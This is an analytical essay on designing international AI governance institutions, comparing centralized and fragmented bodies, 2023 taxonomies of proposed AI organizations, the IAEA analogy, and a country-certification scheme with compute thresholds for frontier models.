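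1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83, or 83 percent.

| | One central body | Five bodies, independent failures | Five bodies, shared cause possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm requires every body to fail | 30% | 0.2% | 20% |
| Harm requires only one to fail | 30% | 83% | 59% |

In the bottom row, a shared cause of failure helps the five bodies, because their failures then tend to happen in the same periods, which leaves more periods with no failure. They still do much worse than the central body. If their failures were independent, each of the five would need a failure chance of about 7 percent to match the central body's 30 percent.

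The top row fits tasks where one success is enough, above all early warning. If several scientific panels or testing institutes look for the same dangerous capability in a new model, the world is warned as soon as one finds it and makes it public. The 0.2 percent figure assumes they use different methods and have separate access to the model. If they run the same tests, or if the developer can shut them all out, the 20 percent figure is more accurate.

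The bottom row fits harms that spread from the most permissive place. If one of five jurisdictions lets a developer release a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, anyone can download it, and strict rules in the other four do little. Nuclear weapons show the same pattern. *IAEA and International Safeguards* reports that India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test in facilities that were not under IAEA safeguards, while the agency was inspecting other Indian facilities. The IAEA was a central body, but it did not close this gap because the rules of the time let a state leave facilities out. For risks like these, coverage without exceptions is more important than the number of institutions, although a single institution may make such coverage easier to achieve.

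Neither row of the table fits risks that stay within one field. If separate bodies handle self-driving cars, medical AI and hiring software, they are not backups for each other. When the one for cars fails, roads become more dangerous but hospitals are unaffected. If each of the five bodies has a 30 percent chance of failing, 1.5 of them fail on average. A central body with the same chance of failing leaves the same share of AI ungoverned on average, but the loss is either total or zero. Many people would accept frequent small failures to avoid a rare complete one. In this case Cihon and colleagues are right that centralization raises the stakes, even though it does not raise the expected loss.

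High-level machine intelligence is probably a shared cause of failure, because if AI systems became that capable before any institution had a mandate to deal with them, five narrow mandates would all become outdated at once.

Cihon and colleagues fear that the public failure of a flagship AI body would discredit better proposals that came later, and the calculation leaves out this risk too. Two precedents are somewhat reassuring. The first UN commission on atomic energy ended in deadlock in the late 1940s, and Eisenhower proposed the IAEA only a few years later. The trade regime grew despite the failure of the International Trade Organization, but in both cases a powerful government wanted to try again.

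### Design remedies

Cihon and colleagues suggest making institutions less brittle through measures such as sunset clauses, periodic renegotiation and modular expansion. Some of these have a better record than others.

Sunset clauses end an agreement on a set date unless its members renew it. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons had a similar provision. It took effect in 1970 for 25 years, after which its members had to decide whether to extend it, and in 1995 they made it permanent. The deadline made members review a treaty that was working, as a sunset clause should. It also gave countries without nuclear weapons some leverage over those that had them, but they lost that leverage when the treaty became permanent.

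An expiry date is risky when renewal is slow. Kyoto's first set of emission targets expired in 2012. Governments agreed on a second set that December, but three-quarters of the parties had to ratify it, and it took legal effect only on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period it covered. For AI, where rules could be out of date within a year or two, short expiry dates combined with ordinary ratification would leave long periods without any rules in force.

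Scheduled renegotiation has the opposite weakness, because the old rules stay in force and nobody has to agree on new ones. The Uruguay Round agreements committed WTO members to reopen talks on farming and services. The talks began on schedule in 2000, and members folded them into a new global round the next year. A decade later, VoxEU reported that the round had no end in sight.

Under a framework treaty with protocols, states first make a general commitment with few obligations, then add detailed rules in protocols as they learn more or as agreement becomes possible. This worked for ozone, where the Vienna Convention of 1985 contained no binding cuts and the Montreal Protocol followed two years later. It has worked less well for climate change, because the United States never ratified the Kyoto Protocol. The convention on conventional weapons has a similar structure and a mixed record too.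 A framework saves time on procedure because a forum and a secretariat are already in place, but it doesn't make states willing to use them.

Amendment without full ratification has the strongest record in technical fields. Under the Montreal Protocol, the parties can tighten limits on chemicals the treaty already covers by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both developed and developing countries. The decision binds every party, including those that voted no, and no parliament has to ratify it. The original treaty required countries to cut the main ozone-destroying chemicals by half. Within five years, the parties had voted to phase them out in industrialized countries by 1996.

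Shipping uses a different method, called tacit acceptance. The 1960 safety treaty required two-thirds of its members to approve each amendment, and several amendments never gained enough support to take effect. Under the 1974 treaty that replaced it, most technical amendments take effect on a set date unless objections come from more than a third of the members, or from members whose fleets make up at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. Governments now update the rules regularly.

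An AI treaty could similarly put its general duties in the main text and its technical details in an annex. The annex might specify which tests a developer must run, or how much computing power a model can use in training before the rules apply to it. Either could become obsolete during a single round of ratification.

Fast amendment also lets a majority, or whoever has captured the organization, weaken the rules as quickly as it can strengthen them, and a state that expects to lose votes may refuse to join. The ozone negotiators limited this danger by allowing the fast procedure only for chemicals already in the treaty. Adding a new chemical still requires an ordinary amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. The parties therefore needed the Kigali Amendment to deal with HFCs.

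## The 2023 taxonomies of international AI institutions

In 2020 Cihon and colleagues asked whether AI governance could stay fragmented or needed a central organization. In 2023 researchers more often listed tasks, such as assessing risks or inspecting data centers, and asked which an international body should do.

Calls for an international AI body had multiplied, but there was little agreement on what it would do. The UN Secretary-General and the founders of OpenAI wanted something like the IAEA, according to Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy*, while others wanted a panel of scientists or a joint laboratory. In June and July 2023, the Carnegie Council and the IEEE's standards association held workshops to identify specific tasks for international governance, according to Carnegie Council's *Soft Law in International AI Governance*.

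Many AI governance initiatives already existed, and any new body would have to find a useful role among them. Tallberg and colleagues cite a Council of Europe inventory that lists 166 initiatives launched by international organizations from 2015 to 2021, compared with 154 by national authorities.

### Four bodies for advanced AI

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) lists eight functions that highly capable, general-purpose AI might require internationally. Four concern research and technology: doing safety research, building consensus on opportunities and risks, developing frontier AI, and giving people access to it. The other four concern rules: setting safety standards, helping countries implement them, monitoring compliance, and controlling inputs such as computing power and data.

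Governments and international bodies were already performing some of the eight functions in 2023. The OECD and the Global Partnership on AI worked on consensus, ISO wrote standards, and the United States, Japan and the Netherlands restricted exports of chips or chipmaking equipment to China. But Ho and colleagues found little help with implementation and little oversight or certification. They grouped the functions into four models, each of which a new or existing institution could take on.

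The **Commission on Frontier AI** would assess the science of AI, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does for the climate. It would have little to assess, because research on the risks of advanced AI was scarce, whereas 234 scientists from 66 countries drew on 14,000 papers for a recent IPCC assessment. Politics could also interfere, because governments nominate the experts under the IPCC model and AI lacks an established discipline that could withstand their pressure. Broad membership would give the commission legitimacy but make agreement harder. Ho and colleagues therefore doubt that a politically representative commission could build consensus, and suggest that a less formal panel might cope better with fast-moving technology.

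The **Advanced AI Governance Organization** comes closest to the central regulator of the earlier debate. It would set standards, help countries apply them and perhaps monitor compliance. Its precedents include the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the IAEA, and the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering. Monitoring could range from self-reporting, as in the Paris Agreement, to inspections of large data centers. More intrusive monitoring is harder to negotiate.

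Ho and colleagues worry that this organization would set standards too slowly and struggle to decide which AI systems to cover, since a frontier model is outdated and widely available a year later. They cite estimates that the computing cost of reaching a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that cost $100 million to train when negotiations began would cost about $1.5 million after 44 months, which is how long it took to found the IAEA. The organization might then have to monitor thousands of developers instead of the handful it was designed for.

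States would also need a reason to join. Ho and colleagues suggest offering access to AI or computing power as a reward, or restricting AI imports from countries the organization has not certified. Many states follow the Financial Action Task Force's rules without being full members, because they think the rules serve their own interests. A small club of like-minded countries could decide faster, but might find it harder to enlist others later.

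The **Frontier AI Collaborative** would be a partnership of governments and companies that buys or builds AI for people the market serves poorly. Its main models are Gavi, which negotiates bulk purchases of vaccines for poor countries, and the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria. Access to AI may do little for people without schools or infrastructure, so other kinds of aid could be a better use of the money. The Collaborative might also spread dangerous technology. Ho and colleagues consider this risk especially serious if the Collaborative uses AI for defense, such as repairing security flaws in power grids, because a system capable of this would probably be dangerous in the wrong hands.

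Lastly, an **AI Safety Project** would bring researchers together on the model of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Safety research benefits everyone, so companies and countries may spend too little on it. But the project could draw scarce researchers away from the companies building the systems, and those companies may not want outsiders to have access to their models. Dual appointments would ease the staffing problem. Some research only requires testing a model through its ordinary interface. Studying a model's inner workings requires a copy of it, but an older model is often enough.

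Ho and colleagues do not claim that this grouping is the best one. They write that the commission and the safety project would make an obvious pair, and that the Collaborative could easily do safety research too.

### Seven models and 49 proposals

In *International AI Institutions* (2023), Matthijs Maas and José Villalobos reviewed 49 proposals for new AI institutions and sorted them into seven models. Maas had also co-written the 2020 framework on the same subject.

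| Model | Common example | A proposal for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific consensus-building | IPCC | A Global AI Observatory with a database of incidents and a registry of important systems |
| Political consensus-building and norm-setting | OECD, G20 | The International AI Organization proposed by Erdélyi and Goldsmith |
| Coordination of policy and regulation | ICAO | The Advanced AI Governance Organization |
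| Enforcement of standards or restrictions | IAEA | An international registry of advanced AI chips |
| Stabilization and emergency response | Financial Stability Board, a group of financial authorities | A Geotechnology Stability Board to coordinate national regulators |
| International joint research | CERN | A public supercomputing center with at least 100,000 advanced chips |
| Distribution of benefits and access | Gavi | The Frontier AI Collaborative |

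An especially large number of proposals dealt with enforcement, many of them versions of an IAEA for AI, but few writers had considered emergencies. Maas and Villalobos point to two precedents that nobody had yet applied to AI: the World Health Organization's procedure for declaring an international health emergency, and the 1986 convention on early notification of nuclear accidents.

The review also collects objections to each model. Governments had carried out joint climate assessments for almost two decades before they founded the IPCC, so an AI panel modeled on it may be premature. Researchers on digital technology often cannot get the data they need from companies. The IAEA had been open for forty years before a 1997 protocol strengthened its inspections. One critic argues that central control over frontier models would mainly benefit the laboratories that are already powerful. Cihon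 and colleagues had worried that companies might capture a central body, but this critic's argument implies that companies would benefit even without capturing it.

The review also suggests that the prospects for cooperation depend on an institution's function. American and Chinese technical experts readily work together on AI standards in transnational standards bodies, but governments are much less willing to cooperate on ethical standards in international organizations. If this pattern holds, a body with a narrow technical task could include rivals that would not join a general AI organization.

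The seven models overlap. The Advanced AI Governance Organization, for example, appears under both coordination and enforcement. The proposal that Kemp and colleagues sent to the UN in 2019 included a scientific panel, a coordinator and a research organization, which they meant as parts of a single regime but which appear under three different models. Sorting the parts by function makes each easier to compare with competing proposals, but it leaves out the plan for how they would work together.

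Maas and Villalobos suggest four ways to combine functions and leave it to later research to decide whether any of them would work:

- a scientific consortium that assesses evidence, runs joint research and shares the benefits
- a forum that builds both scientific and political consensus, and perhaps responds to emergencies
- a regulator that coordinates rules and checks compliance
- a control body that restricts the spread of dangerous AI and decides who gets access to it

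The regulator is the easiest of these to defend, because ICAO already sets standards and monitors whether countries follow them. The forum's weakness is more obvious. Scientific panels try to stay out of policy disputes, and a forum that did both scientific and policy work would remove the clear buffer that Ho and colleagues want between experts and politicians.

The review covers only proposals for new institutions, and Maas and Villalobos point out that governments have other options. A large country can pass laws that affect developers abroad, and states can apply existing international law to AI or give existing organizations more to do. Recent trends often push states toward using existing institutions. The 49 proposals are therefore much better evidence of what scholars and campaigners found interesting than of what governments would create. Most were also vague about what the institution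 would look like.

### Starting from instruments and interests

In *AI and Global Governance* (2023), Veale, Matus and Gorwa start instead with the instruments already in use. They distinguish six: ethics councils, governance by industry, contracts and licenses, standards, international agreements, and national laws that converge or reach across borders. Ho and colleagues refer readers to this review for a fuller overview of existing activity.

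In *Exploring Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Hendrix (2023) interviewed Veale and Gorwa about their work. Veale said that only about three paragraphs of it covered international agreements, because there had been much talk but little progress. He also thought the debate focused too much on the model, as if it were a weapon in a vault. In his view, AI affects people through the companies, data and computing services around it, so its safety depends on how organizations use it. He doubted that an international agency could ever address those uses in enough detail.

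Examining each instrument separately makes it easier to see who can enforce it. Some developers release models under licenses that forbid uses such as discrimination. Only the owner of the rights, or someone the owner appoints, can sue under these licenses, which leaves out the people who suffer the discrimination. Standards are also hard for the public to influence or read. The proposed EU AI Act left many decisions to private standards bodies, where campaign groups rarely have the money or expertise to compete with companies. A single standard can cost about $150, and Veale expected ten to apply at once, so a citizen might have to pay $1,500 to read the rules.

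Veale, Matus and Gorwa also ask who benefits from governance. Companies that help write voluntary rules gain access to senior politicians, which they can use to influence laws on related subjects, such as cloud computing. In the interview, Gorwa cited Microsoft, which endorsed a framework for the responsible use of generative AI right after launching products that he considered irresponsible. He doubted that breaking such a commitment would have consequences. This is one example from a self-described outside observer, and it does not show how often companies behave this way.

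The question applies to the other taxonomies as well. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* has eleven authors, of whom four worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI and a fifth was a contractor for OpenAI. They openly discuss the obstacles, including companies' reluctance to share their models, so there is no sign that they wrote the paper to protect their employers. But their choice of subject matters, because a body concerned with the dangers of the most advanced models could do its job perfectly without affecting the market power of the companies that own them.

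Poorer countries may also gain less than the proposals promise. Gorwa cites the researcher Marie-Therese Png, who describes a paradox of participation in which organizers invite people from these countries to meetings without giving them real control. Maas and Villalobos expect critics to say the same of institutions that distribute AI's benefits. A Frontier AI Collaborative could meet that criticism by giving recipient countries a say in what it buys or builds, though the governments and companies that pay for it might object.

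Starting from existing instruments has a limitation too, because an inventory of them omits work that nobody does yet. In 2023, for instance, nobody inspected data centers for dangerous training runs. Such gaps are easier to find with the functional lists, though studying instruments is a better way to predict who will try to control whatever fills them.

### Which functions need a single provider?

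A list of functions allows centralization to be considered separately for each one. A single provider is most useful when everyone needs to rely on the same answer, while several are better when local needs differ or when only one of them has to succeed.

| Function | Ho and colleagues | Maas and Villalobos | Veale and colleagues | One provider or several? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assess the science | Commission on Frontier AI | Scientific consensus-building | No matching instrument | One main assessment, based on work by many groups |
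| Agree on political norms | Partly the Governance Organization | Political consensus-building | Ethics councils, international agreements | Several at first |
| Set standards | Governance Organization | Coordination of policy | Standards, converging national laws | One per sector or type of test |
| Help countries apply standards | Governance Organization | Coordination of policy | No matching instrument | Several |
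| Monitor and enforce | Governance Organization | Enforcement | Contracts and licenses, national laws | Several inspectors under one set of rules |
| Control chips and other inputs | Governance Organization | Enforcement | National laws that reach abroad | Joint action by the few supplier countries |
| Respond to emergencies | None | Stabilization and emergency response | No matching instrument | One contact point, with many sources of warning |
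| Do safety research | AI Safety Project | Joint research | No matching instrument | Several, unless equipment costs too much |
| Spread access and benefits | Frontier AI Collaborative | Distribution of benefits | Contracts and licenses | Several |

Scientific assessment is a strong candidate for a single international body. If one panel reports that a new model could help terrorists make a biological weapon and another finds the risk negligible, a government that dislikes regulation can cite the second, a form of forum shopping for evidence. A single assessment makes this harder. The research behind it should still come from many independent teams, as it does for the IPCC, which summarizes what others have published.

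But a single assessment is of little use if a major power refuses to believe it. If the United States and China distrusted a joint panel, two separate panels that reached the same conclusion might persuade more people. Several bodies have since begun to assess AI's risks, and *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI’s Risks* notes surprisingly little public discussion of how they should work together. It also warns that AI's effects are harder to measure than those of climate change and more entangled in rivalry between states.

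The case for having one provider in an emergency rests on speed. A government that discovers an AI system attacking hospital networks needs to know whom to call, and other governments need to know whose warning to act on. Two agencies with different alert levels would slow them down. None of the eight functions on Ho and colleagues' list covers emergency response, although it may be the function for which a central body is easiest to justify. States would also have to commit to relatively little, since they can promise to report accidents without giving up control over how they develop AI.

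Setting standards centrally has both benefits and drawbacks. If every country tests models for the same danger in the same way, a company can run the test once and everyone can compare the results. But a single body would not know enough about hospitals, courts and power stations to write good rules for all of them. Veale makes this criticism of the general standards bodies the EU relies on. National or regional inspectors can also divide the work of monitoring, provided the rules cover every country and laboratory.

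Some functions may not need an international provider. In *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?*, Dennis, Clare and colleagues (2024) examined nine policy areas covering data, computing power and models. They looked for four reasons states cooperate: cross-border effects, regulatory arbitrage, differences in countries' capacity to govern, and the need for systems to work together. A problem with none of these features is probably better left to national governments, because international cooperation is slow and expensive.

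### Who coordinates the new bodies?

The taxonomies kept much of the 2020 framework. They still rely on precedent, and they still include the slowness of large organizations and the trade-off between breadth and depth, now as obstacles to particular models. But each precedent now supports a narrower claim, which is easier for a critic to test. Cihon and colleagues used the WTO to show what a central institution can do in general, whereas Ho and colleagues use ICAO to show how an organization might set standards and check whether countries adopt them.

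Cihon and colleagues had thought that a central body would have more political power than several small ones. The 2023 taxonomies also leave out this effect because they list functions separately. Yet Ho and colleagues rely on it when they suggest that countries could get access to the Collaborative's AI in return for accepting the Governance Organization's rules, a bargain neither body could offer alone.

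The bargain could bring the two bodies' mandates into conflict. A poor country might want the Collaborative's AI for its hospitals but not have met the Governance Organization's safety standards. Refusing would deny the technology to people the Collaborative was founded to help, but agreeing would remove the reward for meeting the standards. Ho and colleagues do not say which body would decide. The trade and biodiversity agreements came into similar conflict over plant genes.

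Adding bodies creates more possible conflicts between mandates. With n bodies there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so four bodies have 6 possible conflicts and seven have 21. If four new bodies joined five existing ones, there would be 36. Most of these pairs would never conflict, but someone has to keep track of the ones that do.

Ho and colleagues list harmonizing national rules among their goals, but none of their eight functions is to coordinate the international bodies themselves. Maas and Villalobos do ask whether an AI institution should be tightly centralized, or whether one or more new institutions could orchestrate the work of many others, but they leave the question open. The coordinator that Kemp and colleagues proposed in 2019 would have coordinated these bodies, though its powers were unclear.

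Maas (2024), in *Crafting International Institutions for Advanced AI*, still listed the choice between one world AI organization and many among the key questions. A UN University paper, *Towards a UN Role in Governing Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models* (2023), had concluded that no existing institution could serve as a template and that the UN should combine several approaches. According to Brookings, the website of the 2025 AI summit in Paris called AI governance piecemeal but said that a single initiative was not the answer.

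Merging the bodies would give someone the authority to settle conflicts between them, but the conflicts would continue inside the merged body. The IAEA's Board of Governors must balance promoting nuclear energy against policing it, and an AI organization that both distributed and policed models would need a similar board. In the hospital example, the decision would depend on which countries had seats, because those that wanted access to AI might vote to supply the model and those that feared its misuse might vote to withhold it.

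## From all AI to frontier AI

The 2020 debate was mostly about a body responsible for AI in general, while many of the 2023 proposals were about a handful of very capable models. A body for those models would deal with a few companies, the states that host them and the suppliers of their chips, and this changes several of the arguments about centralization.

Cihon and colleagues had left room for such a narrower body in 2020. One subject they suggested for it was high-level machine intelligence, the test case in their journal article. In their conference paper, they singled it out as a concern because no international law clearly covered it, forum shopping could delay its regulation, and its arrival might change the risks faster than an older institution could update its mandate.

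High-level machine intelligence is awkward to regulate because it did not exist in 2020 and nobody could say what it would look like. Frontier AI is easier to identify because companies train it in large data centers, which need specialized chips and a lot of electricity, and governments can measure both.

### The nuclear analogy

The best-known proposal for a narrower body is OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), in which Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for AI far more capable than any existing system. They thought AI could surpass experts in most fields within ten years. The agency would have authority over any project above a threshold of capability or resources such as computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards, restrict deployment and demand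 a certain level of security. Companies could voluntarily adopt some of these measures first, and individual countries could follow before the agency existed.

Systems below the threshold would not need licenses or audits of this kind. Individual countries would decide what an AI is allowed to say. The three founders considered the risks of the systems then in use comparable to those of other internet technologies, so the agency would not have regulated OpenAI's products at the time. This was convenient for the company, but it would also have been among the first to be regulated if it had built what it was aiming for.

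On June 12, 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres backed the idea, as did the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, according to Global News' *AI watchdog agency proposal gets backing from UN chief* (2023). Guterres sounded tentative in the transcript, United Nations' *Secretary-General Urges Broad Engagement from All Stakeholders*. He liked the IAEA's expertise and what he called its limited regulatory functions, but pointed out that only member states could create such an agency. He also said that norms written today would probably be outdated tomorrow, and wanted governments, companies and others to keep revising non-binding codes. That approach is hard to reconcile with the IAEA, which is based on a treaty. In July he told the Security Council that he welcomed calls for a new UN entity inspired by the IAEA, the civil aviation organization ICAO or the climate panel, according to the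 United Nations. He had not settled on what the new entity would do, since the first of those bodies inspects, the second sets standards and the third assesses science.

The analogy with the IAEA works best for chips. Like the nuclear material the IAEA tracks, a chip can be in only one place at a time. But a trained model is a file, so someone can steal a copy that works just as well as the original and leave the original in place.

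The IAEA also has limits as a model. North Korea expelled its inspectors and left the agency in 1994, according to Quartz, and in 2019 the agency's director general said that budget cuts and the spread of nuclear technology had made it hard to keep up with inspections. An AI agency would face a further difficulty, because its inspectors would have to start with the states that lead in frontier AI. Under the non-proliferation treaty, by contrast, inspectors check the declarations of states without nuclear weapons, and the nuclear powers have a common interest in keeping those states from acquiring them.

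### Six considerations for a narrower body

In 2020 the political power a single body could have was an argument for centralization, although the WTO's influence owed much to its members' markets. A body governing frontier AI could draw similar influence from advanced chips, which every leading developer needs and few countries supply. Investment is also concentrated. In 2022 the United States and China accounted for about 70 percent of private AI investment among fifteen leading countries. An agreement between a few governments could therefore cover most frontier development, but the body would have little power over those governments unless they gave it some.

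Centralization saves less time and money if the international body covers only frontier AI instead of all AI. A shared staff would help governments that want to test frontier models, since they all need the same scarce engineers. But a small country or campaign group that also cares about surveillance and hiring software would still have to attend separate meetings on those issues.

Founding a body should be quicker when few states have to agree. Twelve countries settled the IAEA's text in about eight weeks. Larger groups can also be quick. In late 1944, 52 governments took about a month to negotiate the convention that created ICAO. But a body limited to frontier AI would be more brittle. Frontier models change faster than most uses of AI, so its rules would go out of date sooner. It would also depend on the few companies it regulated for most of its technical knowledge.

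Narrowing the subject to frontier AI does the most to ease the trade-off between broad membership and demanding rules. Rules for every use of AI need nearly every country to take part, because every country uses AI. Demanding rules for frontier AI could work with a handful of members, as long as they include all the important developers. But with fewer members, each one is harder to do without. Negotiators weakened the Paris Agreement to accommodate the United States, and an agreement on frontier AI would face the same pressure from both the United States and China.

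Limiting governance to frontier AI changes how forum shopping happens. A developer that needs large data centers and scarce chips can operate in fewer places. But a state can still choose a bilateral deal over the central body, a company can keep a training run just below the threshold for oversight, and a government can classify a project as military.

A frontier body could coordinate policy by setting common rules on computing power, but it would have to divide responsibility with every body that regulates a particular use of AI. Suppose a hospital uses a frontier model to plan treatments. The frontier body may have approved the model after finding that it cannot help anyone build a weapon. That finding would not show whether the model recommends the right dose, but the hospital might take the approval to cover both.

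On these six points, the case for a central body is stronger for frontier AI than for AI in general, mostly because frontier AI has few developers. If the number of developers grew, most of this difference would disappear.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

The most detailed design from this period is by Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. Its twelve authors include Lewis Ho and José Villalobos, who had each co-written one of the 2023 taxonomies, and two employees of Microsoft. Their International AI Organization (IAIO) would certify countries and leave companies to national regulators. It would work as follows:

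1. A group of states, perhaps only a few major ones at first, founds the IAIO and agrees on minimum standards.
2. Each state writes the standards into its own law and sets up an agency to enforce them on companies.
3. The IAIO examines whether the state has the right laws and can enforce them, and grants or refuses certification.
4. Certified states ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified places. They can also stop exporting chips and other inputs to those places.
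5. After some lead time, these trade bans become a condition of certification, so a state that drops them loses its own access.

The standards could require three kinds of license. Developers would need one to train or deploy a model whose training takes more than a certain amount of computation, for example 10²⁴ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). AI companies would need a second kind to train any model at that scale, and data centers with more than, say, 1,000 advanced chips would need a third. A licensed data center could not rent computing power to an unlicensed company, and would have to report which customers were training frontier models.

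Countries that could not afford an agency could ask the IAIO to monitor their companies, but would still impose any penalties themselves.

The design borrows from three existing regimes.

| Body | What it examines | Who acts on the result |
|---|---|---|
| International Civil Aviation Organization | How well a state oversees its airlines and airports | The United States can bar the airlines of a state that falls short, and China and the EU have related policies |
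| International Maritime Organization | Whether a state applies the shipping rules | Ports can detain the state's ships or refuse them entry |
| Financial Action Task Force | Whether a state has laws against money laundering and whether they work | The task force puts weak states on a "grey" or "black" list |

All three publish judgments but have no police force, so they rely on states with something to withhold to act on those judgments. Trager and colleagues think the fifth step would make enforcement more reliable. Punishing a rule-breaker usually takes political effort, and each state would rather leave it to the others. If the bans are already in every member's law, enforcement is the default, and states have to make an effort to avoid it. But a single departure could then do more damage. If a member with a very large market left, the others would have to cut off trade with it, and some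 might prefer to leave too.

The precedents' good record is weaker evidence of their effectiveness than it seems. Civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944, the year governments founded ICAO, to 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers grew many thousandfold. Better engines, radar and training must account for much of this improvement. The share of countries complying with the money-laundering task force's recommendations rose from 36 percent in 2012 to 76 percent in 2022, which shows that listing countries changes their laws. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell whether these changes have reduced money laundering.

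The import ban would also be harder to enforce for AI than for aviation, because airport officials can see which country a plane comes from, but customs officers can't see whether car parts were designed with an AI model from an uncertified country. The certified timber industry has a similar problem, since one plank looks like another, and handles it by auditing every company that owns the wood between the forest and the shop. Doing the same for AI would mean paperwork for much of world trade. So the body could have a narrow subject and still need very broad enforcement, unless members applied the ban only to AI products themselves, which would be easier to police but weaker.

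Trade law is another difficulty. In the tuna case, a trade panel rejected an American ban that depended on how fishermen caught the fish. A ban on goods because of the AI used to make them would also depend on how the goods were produced. Trager and colleagues believe exceptions for safety and national security would cover such a ban, and say these "arguably" extend to production methods. The chip export controls are easier to defend under trade law because they concern the product itself.

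In the terms of the 2020 debate, the proposal is a hybrid. One organization sets standards and judges countries, but national agencies inspect and national governments impose penalties.

### Will the frontier stay narrow?

"Frontier" can mean the most capable models at a given time, which are always few, or, as Trager and colleagues use it, general-purpose models capable enough to endanger public safety. The second group keeps growing, because a capability that was rare and expensive when it first appeared becomes cheaper to reproduce.

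Better training methods are one reason. Suppose a dangerous capability takes C operations to produce today, and the amount needed falls by a factor of g each year. The time until it takes only T operations is

t = log(C / T) / log(g)

With C at 10²⁶, two plausible rates give these results:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Time until 10²⁵ is enough | Time until 10²⁴ is enough | Needed after 44 months |
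|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 1.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Sixfold | 1.3 years | 2.6 years | 1.4 × 10²³ |

The last column uses the time between Eisenhower's proposal of the IAEA and the agency's opening. A threshold of 10²⁵ set at the time of the proposal would no longer cover the capability at either rate when the agency opened. A threshold of 10²⁴ would still cover it at the slower rate but not at the faster one.

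Regulators can lower the threshold, and Trager and colleagues expect them to adjust it, but a lower threshold covers more developers. Suppose, for illustration, that five organizations can afford a training run of 10²⁶ operations, and that ten times as many can afford a run one-tenth the size. The body would then have to supervise 50 organizations at a threshold of 10²⁵ and 500 at 10²⁴. Many of them might be in countries that had no reason to join at the beginning.

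The threshold for data centers would have to change too. If an advanced chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, a center with 1,000 of them needs about eight years for a training run of 10²⁶ operations, so it is of little concern. It needs only 29 days for a run of 10²⁴. Once 10²⁴ operations are enough to produce the dangerous capability, a center too small to require a license can do it in a month. A developer could also split a run among several small centers, which is why Trager and colleagues want data centers to report large training runs.

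Copying is the faster route. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so when a developer publishes its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), people who could never have trained it can use it. The time available to prepare for a new capability therefore depends on how far these open-weight models trail the best ones. If the gap were six months, the world would have about that long before anyone could download the capability. Trager and colleagues allowed six months for governments to agree on the structure of the IAIO alone.

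The gap also depends on policy. A regime could require the leading open-weight developers to test a model before publishing it, or to withhold it, but only if it included them. Without them, it would mainly delay the dangers it was created to address.

A body for frontier AI can therefore stay small only if it tracks just the leading models, which means dropping older ones that are still dangerous. If it instead tracks every model above a fixed level of danger, it will gradually need the wide membership that its narrow subject was supposed to make unnecessary. Tracking just the leading models still gives governments early warning of what will soon be widely available, and time to repair software or stock up on vaccines.

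### What falls outside

Many harms of AI do not depend on the size of the model. A small program can reject job applicants unfairly or help the police track dissidents. Guterres said at the press conference where he supported an AI agency that future catastrophes should not distract from the damage digital technology was already doing. The Carnegie Endowment argued in September 2023 that theories of superintelligence rest on questionable assumptions, partly extrapolated from recent progress. It added that political leaders were poorly equipped to judge such claims amid the hype.

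Supporters of a frontier body can reply that it does not have to be the only one. A body that also handled hiring software would need other experts and many more members, and might do neither job well. The Council on Foreign Relations, which expects fragmented rules for the adoption of AI, treats adoption separately from infrastructure such as chips and data centers. Its forecast is consistent with having many regulators for uses of AI and one for large-scale training. Limited political attention weakens this reply, because governments that had just spent two years negotiating over superintelligence might be reluctant to start new talks on surveillance.

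The doubts about superintelligence count against OpenAI's version more than against the IAIO. A model does not need to surpass humanity to help someone make a biological weapon, and the IAIO's standards could apply to existing models.

Trager and colleagues exclude military AI from the IAIO, along with anything else a state builds under its direct authority for sensitive purposes such as intelligence. They did so because they expected arms control to be slow and because companies were doing most of the leading work. In 2022 American companies invested about $47 billion in AI, compared with about $3 billion from the federal government. Civilian rules might also influence the military, which relies on civilian suppliers and could later adopt monitoring methods that had worked elsewhere.

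National laws make similar exceptions. The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems sold exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, and *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found comparable exceptions across the countries it studied. Any rules that do apply to these systems are often unpublished, so outsiders cannot tell whether they exist. The exceptions could defeat the purpose of these laws, because a government that thought a civilian model was becoming strategically important could take over the project and so exempt the most dangerous training run in the country.

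### Inspection between rivals

A state with a leading AI industry has good reason to keep foreign inspectors out, since they might learn how its companies train their models. Some states are believed to have used the IAEA to obtain nuclear secrets. Partly for this reason, Trager and colleagues proposed that the IAIO certify countries. American regulators would inspect American companies and Chinese regulators Chinese ones, so the IAIO would see much less than if it inspected the companies itself.

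This protects secrets, but the United States would have to trust that Chinese regulators were strict with Chinese companies, and the IAIO could not verify that without looking at some of what the companies were doing. Withholding more information from the IAIO therefore gives a rival less reason to trust its certificate.

Setting the computing threshold raises the same difficulty. Suppose a company secretly finds a method that makes training ten times more efficient. It can then use 10²⁵ operations to train a model that regulators believe requires 10²⁶, and stay below the threshold. Its own government may know about the method, but telling the IAIO could expose the method to others. The company could partly solve this by reporting how much computation a model used and how well it performed, so that the IAIO can estimate efficiency without seeing the method. This helps only if the company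 also reports models below the threshold.

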